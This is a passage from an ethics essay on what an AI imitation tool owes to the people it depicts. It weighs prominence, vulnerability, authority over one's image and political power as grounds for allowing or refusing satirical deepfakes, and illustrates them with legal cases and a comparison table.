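Goodin also thinks it is irrelevant how someone became vulnerable, so a politician who chose public life would not lose protection for that reason. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, disagree, following the philosopher Eva Kittay, who argued that this history matters in deciding who should fairly bear responsibility. For AI, this objection may strengthen the duty. A company whose model learned to reproduce a woman's face from her photographs helped create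 the danger she is in, which gives it more responsibility than a bystander who is merely able to help.

### Assessing vulnerability without prying

To find out how badly an imitation would hurt someone, an AI could search for information about their job, money, health and past relationships. It would then be investigating a stranger in order to protect them, and what it found could help an abuser. For example, if a chatbot cited a person's recent treatment for depression as its reason for refusing a request, it would show the user a way to hurt that person.

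Contextual integrity, a principle that Wellyanto and colleagues apply to private messages, is another reason not to search. Someone who describes an illness in an online support group has not agreed to let a chatbot use that information to assess them.

Listing vulnerable groups is not enough either. Rogers and colleagues explain how this approach went wrong in medical research ethics. Critics found that it focused too much on whether people could give informed consent and missed other dangers, such as researchers with conflicts of interest. As the lists grew, nearly everyone came to count as vulnerable. Excluding groups such as pregnant women from research also left doctors knowing less about how to treat them. A chatbot that refused every joke about a disabled cabinet minister would make a similar mistake by protecting him from ordinary politics.

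An AI can learn a lot from the request itself about how an imitation might harm the person, without researching them. For example, the user may ask for a confession or a sexual scene, upload private messages, or say that the text is for the person's employer. The AI will still miss some sensitivities, such as when a birthday joke mentions a marriage that has just ended, but a friend writing the joke could miss that too.

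### Powerful people who are easily hurt

A satirical video might hurt a prime minister more than a joke would hurt most private people, especially if it led to her losing an election. If an AI's duty depended only on how much harm an imitation might do, she could claim strong protection from satire just when voters most needed to hear criticism of her.

Goodin gives a partial answer when he describes his principle as mainly an argument for helping people in "dire need." A leader who hates being laughed at is not in dire need. Citizens, in turn, depend on the prime minister's decisions for their safety and income, so she has duties to them, and ridicule is one way to press her to meet those duties.

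But this answer requires a separate judgment about which harms count. Losing an election because voters laughed at a foolish policy may hurt as much as losing a job because of a false rumor, but voters are entitled to remove a leader. Vulnerability alone does not explain this difference, though it does explain why even a prime minister deserves protection from a sexual deepfake.

### Kirkpatrick on authority over one's image

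James Ravi Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at Face Value* that deepfakes can wrong people without harming them. Similarly, most people would say that a trespasser who walks through your house while you are away and breaks nothing has wronged you, although he did you no harm.

His argument starts from the premise that we all have an interest in deciding what others may do with our image and in being the only author of the actions and performances that others attribute to us. A deepfake uses a person's face or voice to create a performance they never gave. Making one without permission therefore takes away a decision that was theirs to make, even if nobody else ever sees it. He does not mention fame in this argument, so a senator and a caretaker have the same basic claim under it.

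Kirkpatrick illustrates it with a forged check. A owes B £50 and intends to pay, but B first steals A's checkbook, forges A's signature on a check for £50 and cashes it. B has received only what A owed him, but he has still wronged A, because the payment was A's to authorize. Similarly, Chuck Schumer really did say the words in the Republican deepfake of him, but on this view its makers still wronged him by forging his performance.

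This also means that a label does not remove the wrong, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it acceptable.

Kirkpatrick explains why people may still draw each other by distinguishing depiction from simulation. A painter or cartoonist interprets the subject through their own skill, and the result is a work about the subject. A deepfake processes a person's face or voice to produce what appears to be a performance by them. Kirkpatrick would allow a realistic oil painting of a celebrity or a crude, embarrassing cartoon of a politician without their permission.

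The distinction is less clear for some imitations. An image generator that makes an obvious cartoon of a senator has processed pictures of her face, but the result looks like a drawing. A human impressionist can sound exactly like a singer without any software. Kirkpatrick seems to think that both the method and the result matter, since he emphasizes biometric data but is also concerned about simulating someone's presence.

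Writing is another difficult case. A false written apology does not use the person's face or voice, so his main argument does not cover it. But it attributes an act to someone who did not perform it, which seems to violate the interest in authorship that the argument is based on.

Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will see nothing wrong with a deepfake that its maker keeps private. He calls this a stalemate between intuitions and offers his account mainly to people who already think such a deepfake is wrong. Someone who thinks every wrong must harm somebody can reasonably remain unconvinced.

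### The cost for satire

If Kirkpatrick is right, a realistic deepfake that mocks a prime minister wrongs her even if a large label stays on screen throughout. The satirist could draw her instead, but a drawing would lose some of the force of watching a leader appear to admit what she has always denied.

A strict rule might prevent deepfakes like those Hang Lu tested in an experiment in *Fighting fake news with fake faces*, which showed Donald Trump taking back his own false statements about wind energy. The 1,346 participants saw a serious, gently humorous or satirical version, or a real video of Trump on another subject. All three deepfakes reduced belief in the false statements, although nearly 80% of participants recognized the video they saw as fake, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*. The gently humorous version worked best among people who liked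 Trump.

Trump had not authorized a retraction, so on Kirkpatrick's view even this well-meant correction would wrong him. Lu's experiment did not compare the deepfake with a cartoon or a written correction, so it does not show that the deepfake was necessary. The deepfakes did not change support for policies.

De Ruiter defends a related "right to digital self-representation." She argues that our faces and voices are so closely tied to who we are that others may not use them in realistic footage to present us in ways we would object to. The right does not give people full control over how others portray them. She judges a deepfake by whether the person depicted would object, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended.

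De Ruiter's view is more flexible than Kirkpatrick's. She would accept a deepfake without explicit permission if there was no reason to expect the person to disapprove, its maker disclosed that it was fake, and nobody meant any harm. A leader who would object to a satirical deepfake would therefore have grounds to complain even if it was labeled as fake. This would give a thin-skinned leader more protection than one who enjoys jokes about himself, which seems a poor way to decide what citizens may see.

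Gareth Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, offers a way to reduce this drawback. He mainly discusses interactive imitations, which users can question, befriend or insult. In his central example, from *Star Trek*, an engineer has a computer simulate a colleague from her professional records to help with a technical problem, then becomes attached to the simulation. When he meets the real woman, she discovers the simulation and is angry. Young concludes that permission to know about a person does not include permission to simulate them.

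Young treats the right as a presumption that good enough reasons can outweigh. A short private simulation that the user immediately deletes might violate it only weakly. Vulnerability, an imbalance of power or commercial use can make the violation more serious, while satire of a public figure may be justified. Everyone starts with the same claim, but whether an imitation is permissible can differ from person to person.

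Hayleigh Bosher, a legal scholar at Brunel University, proposes that British law give everyone an automatic personality right that lasts until 70 years after death, with exceptions for free expression. But such exceptions need their own justification, because giving everyone an equal right does not explain why a satirist may override a prime minister's claim more easily than a caretaker's.

### Power and public role

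One explanation is that a prime minister makes decisions that other people have to live with, so they need to be free to ridicule how she uses her power. Since that need concerns what she does in office, an AI may imitate her more freely in commentary on her official conduct, but not on the rest of her life.

Suppose a health minister closes three hospitals. On this view, an AI could help make a clearly labeled video of her proudly opening a parking lot on the site of one, but her office would not justify a video about her divorce.

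American law began close to this position. The *Sullivan* rule originally covered falsehoods about an official's "conduct in office," as Leonard Levy notes in his entry on *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* The justices later disagreed about whether the rule should depend on the type of person suing or the type of speech, according to the textbook chapter *Unprotected Categories*. An allowance based on power would depend on both, because it requires a powerful person and a topic connected to that power.

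Official conduct is hard to separate from private life. A minister's drinking is a private matter until it affects her work, for example if she arrives drunk at an emergency meeting. In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), decided months after *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court extended the rule to anything that might touch on an official's fitness for office. A determined critic can connect almost anything to fitness. An AI could use a narrower test and ask which decision or duty the imitation comments on. The hospital video would easily pass this test, but most jokes about the divorce would fail it.

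People outside government also hold power. The owner of a large social network decides what millions of people see, so the same reasoning should apply to those decisions. It would not usually apply to a film actor, however famous, because nobody has to obey him. This makes the view stricter about celebrity impressions than most people are. A defender of the view could allow such impressions for other reasons, such as that they comment on films the actor chose to make.

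An allowance for criticism is not an allowance for deception, so it would not cover a call like the fake Biden robocall.

### Comparing the four views

Suppose a user wants a realistic, clearly labeled video that makes fun of someone who hasn't consented. The table shows the likely answer on each view. The equal-duty column follows Kirkpatrick's strict version, which would still permit a drawing. The last column assumes that an AI needs consent for a realistic video unless the video comments on someone's use of power.

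| Request | Less duty to the famous | More duty to the vulnerable | Equal duty | Power and public role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure judge's harsh sentences | Refuse | Probably allow | Refuse | Allow |
| A famous child actor's tantrum | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A wealthy film star's vanity | Allow | Probably allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| A new council member's vote to close a library | Probably refuse | Allow with care | Refuse | Allow |
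| A student in a viral clip, that week | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same student, ten years later | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Any of them in a false confession passed off as real | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

All four views also give an AI reason to refuse to make a sexual deepfake of any of these people, since having access to reporters or a public career doesn't justify making one.

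#### The judge and the child actor

A judge jails people for unpaid fines in a county where few residents know her name. A ten-year-old child has starred in a film that millions of people have seen. If prominence lowers an AI's duties to a person, the AI should protect the judge from jokes about her sentences and let users mock the child.

A good reply to this result is that the child did not really choose fame, but it makes choice more important than prominence. It also doesn't resolve the judge's case, since she chose an office with great power over other people and would remain protected because she is obscure.

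Vulnerability and power give better answers here than prominence does. The child could suffer from the video for years and has no power that anyone needs to criticize. The judge's sentencing decisions are a proper subject for satire, but if the user wanted the video to include her home address, her vulnerability to angry defendants would be a strong reason to refuse.

#### The film star and the council member

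A film star has lawyers, a publicist and enough money to stop working. A woman who won her first local council election last month has an ordinary job and answers her own email. An AI that considered only prominence, or only vulnerability, would be more careful with the council member than with the film star. An AI that considered only political power would give users more freedom to mock the council member, at least about council business.

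A new council member is most vulnerable when an imitation makes her appear guilty of something. In two of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments on fake confessions, the man confessing was a fictional local politician called John Carter. Viewers often relied on his confession even with a warning. Like Carter, a new council member has no reputation with most viewers that might make them doubt what they see.

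What an AI owes an imitated person should depend on what the imitation shows as well as who the person is. If a councillor voted to close a library, a labeled video of her locking it and throwing the key into a river exaggerates a public vote, but one of her taking an envelope of cash from a developer suggests a crime, and the label may not prevent the damage. She also has only one vote among many, which is a reason to mock her less harshly than a mayor who made the decision alone.

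The film star has no similar public duties, but her wealth does not make her consent less important. Her wealth may reduce the harm from a silly video about her vanity, but this affects an AI's duties only if they depend on harm rather than on her authority over her own image.

#### The viral student, then and now

A 19-year-old student shouts at a bus driver, and millions of people watch the clip. Ten years later she is a nurse, and few people remember it. If an AI owes people less the more prominent they are, it owes her least during the week when strangers are writing to her university to demand that it expel her. She has little control over the attention that week, and a fake clip of her could make her situation much worse.

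A decade later, fewer people are looking for her, but an imitation could revive the story among patients and colleagues who had never heard it. Reporters who once wanted her side would probably not return her call, so she may be less able to respond to a fake than when she was briefly famous.

Courts have disagreed about whether public interest in a person expires. William James Sidis was a famous child prodigy who lectured to Harvard mathematicians at 11. In 1937 *The New Yorker* described his obscure adult life, and he sued. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 1940 because the public still had a legitimate interest in whether he had fulfilled his early promise. In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979), Justice Harry Blackmun argued that a man briefly in the news in 1958 was no longer a public figure by 1974. The majority left open whether someone can lose that status over time.

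The European Court of Justice has given more weight to the passage of time. In its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, it held that people can ask a search engine to remove outdated results about them from searches for their names, unless their role in public life gives the public a strong enough interest in the information.

These cases concerned true information, so they give little support to putting invented words in the student's mouth at either date. They also suggest a difference between the student and the judge. After the judge retires, people may still need to examine and mock the sentences she imposed, because they affected other people's lives. That need concerns her record in office, so it gives an AI no reason to invent scenes from her retirement.
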